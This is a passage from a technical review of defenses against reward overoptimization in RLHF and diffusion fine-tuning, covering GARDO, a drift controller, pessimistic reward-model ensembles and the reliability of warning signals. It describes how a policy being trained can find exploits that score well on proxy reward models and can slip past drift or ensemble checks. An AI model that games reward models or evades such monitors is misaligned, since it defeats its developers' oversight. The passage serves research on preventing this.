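where w is the share of the other images in the batch that x beats. The proxy supplies one ranking, and two auxiliary reward models, which judge beauty and agreement with the prompt, supply the others. If an image beats 95% of the batch according to the proxy but only 30% and 40% according to the auxiliary models, U is 0.60. Roughly the 10% of images with the highest U receive a penalty with β = 0.04, and the rest receive none.

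The method also resets the reference policy whenever KL passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it doesn't. A third component gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on two tasks, rendering legible text and composing the requested objects. The table compares the task scores with scores from HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences that was not used in training.

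| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text task | Composition score | HPSv3 after composition task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| β = 0.01 on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty and resets kept almost the full task score and avoided over 60% of the drop in HPSv3. Penalizing every image protected HPSv3 better but lowered the composition score by 13 points out of 100. The full method also generalized better. After training on scenes with one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with β = 0.04 on every image.

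These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing which images to penalize. A coefficient of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 over the batch, which is between the two constants in the table. A constant of 0.004 with the same resets would be the natural control. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it needs auxiliary reward models, which could take a lot of compute to run for video.

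### General Preference RL: a controller for drift

The controller in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) needs no auxiliary models. The paper's preference model compares responses along three dimensions, which correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The method normalizes each dimension before adding them up, so that none can dominate just because its numbers are larger.

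The warning sign is a change in how the policy's responses differ. Let α_l be dimension l's share of the total variance in scores between responses to the same prompt. Drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training:

$$D(t)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(t)}\,\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

If the shares start out equal, drift passes the threshold of 0.2 when one dimension accounts for about 65% of the variance. The controller then reduces the weight of that dimension and multiplies β by 1.5 at each update, up to a maximum of 0.20. When drift falls below the threshold, the controller multiplies β by 0.99 at each update until it returns to its starting value of 0.01. β can therefore rise to its maximum in eight updates but takes about 300 to come back down.

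Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for five epochs, or passes through the prompts. The table gives its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, for each of two preference model sizes.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
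| 2 billion | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

By the fifth epoch, runs with the controller scored 9 to 11 points higher than runs without it, but much of that gap came from preventing a decline. When each run is measured at its best epoch, the gain was only 0.9 points with the larger preference model and 2.5 with the smaller one. As with Fu and colleagues' reward shaping, the main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment.

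The reason for the improvement is less clear. The controller changes both β and the weights of the dimensions, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Without the controller, drift for the larger preference model was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, below the threshold of 0.2. The controller can have helped by then only if drift had passed the threshold earlier in training.

A more sensitive controller isn't necessarily safer. With a threshold of 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was 52.4%, slightly below the 52.8% without a controller. Useful learning also concentrates variance, because some prompts call for more accuracy or more helpfulness, and an early correction undoes that learning. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the controller will stabilize, and that it can't correct for a quality the preference model doesn't represent. An exploit that raised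 all three scores in proportion would leave the shares, and therefore the measured drift, unchanged.

### Pessimism about uncertain answers

Developers can lower the reward of answers that the reward model is unsure about, instead of changing β over time. They usually measure uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking how much their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest one or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With PPO, these methods always reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without lowering performance.

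Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but who pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best choice is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]\;\approx\;\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

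where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores. The approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed. A very large β gives the mean of the ensemble and a β near zero gives its lowest score, so both are special cases of the same rule.

Suppose five reward models score an exploit at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five score an honest answer at 1.

| β | Exploit, exact formula | Exploit, normal approximation | Honest answer |
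|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23 | 1 |

With the ordinary mean, the exploit scores 2 at every β, so a schedule that keeps lowering β eventually reaches the threshold at which the exploit takes over. With the pessimistic reward, the exploit scores less than the honest answer once β is below about 2.6, and lowering β further makes the exploit less attractive. This could make it much safer to increase the pressure during training, because the reward becomes more pessimistic as the pressure grows. The last row also shows the weakness of the approximation, which gives the exploit a score far below any ensemble member's.

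This argument holds only if at least one reward model detects the exploit. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical error of 71% with five models, and the same formula gives 32% with twenty. For simplicity, they tie the adversary's β to the policy's, although the two could differ. Their paper contains no experiments.

### Can the warning sign be trusted?

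Any measure used to warn that the reward model is becoming unreliable is itself a proxy. GARDO's auxiliary models never contribute to the reward directly, but an image that scores well on them escapes the penalty, so training still favours images that score well on all three models. As pressure grows, the policy may find exploits that score too highly on all three. The gradient norm is also a proxy, and although Ackermann and colleagues found that it fell as the proxy reward became more accurate, it can miss a broad error because such an error has no steep slope.

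Reward models in an ensemble can also share errors. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, annotators compare answers A and C only once and happen to prefer the worse one. Five reward models trained to completion on these data would all learn the same mistake, and their agreement would look like certainty. Training each model on a different random resample would help, because a resample of the same size omits any particular comparison about 37% of the time, so at least one of the five models would be trained without this one in 90% of cases. But resampling does not help with a preference for length that runs through all the data, which only reward models built from different data or new human judgements could expose.

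Thresholds also require measurements of true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compare need some access to the true objective. A few measurements may be enough, because the formula at the start of this section requires only the sign of a correlation. With 100 labelled responses from the current policy, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero. Mistakes about the sign are most likely when the correlation is close to zero, but true reward is then near its peak, so a little more or less pressure makes almost no difference to it.

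Rare exploits make this check less reliable if the developer picks answers at random. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the exploit makes up 1.3% of answers, so 100 random answers have a 27% chance of containing none, and the proxy would then look perfect. If the developer instead generates 2,000 answers and asks people to judge the 100 with the highest proxy scores, about 26 of those would be exploits. The same number of labels would then reveal the problem while true reward was still rising, in time to hold β constant or refit the reward model.
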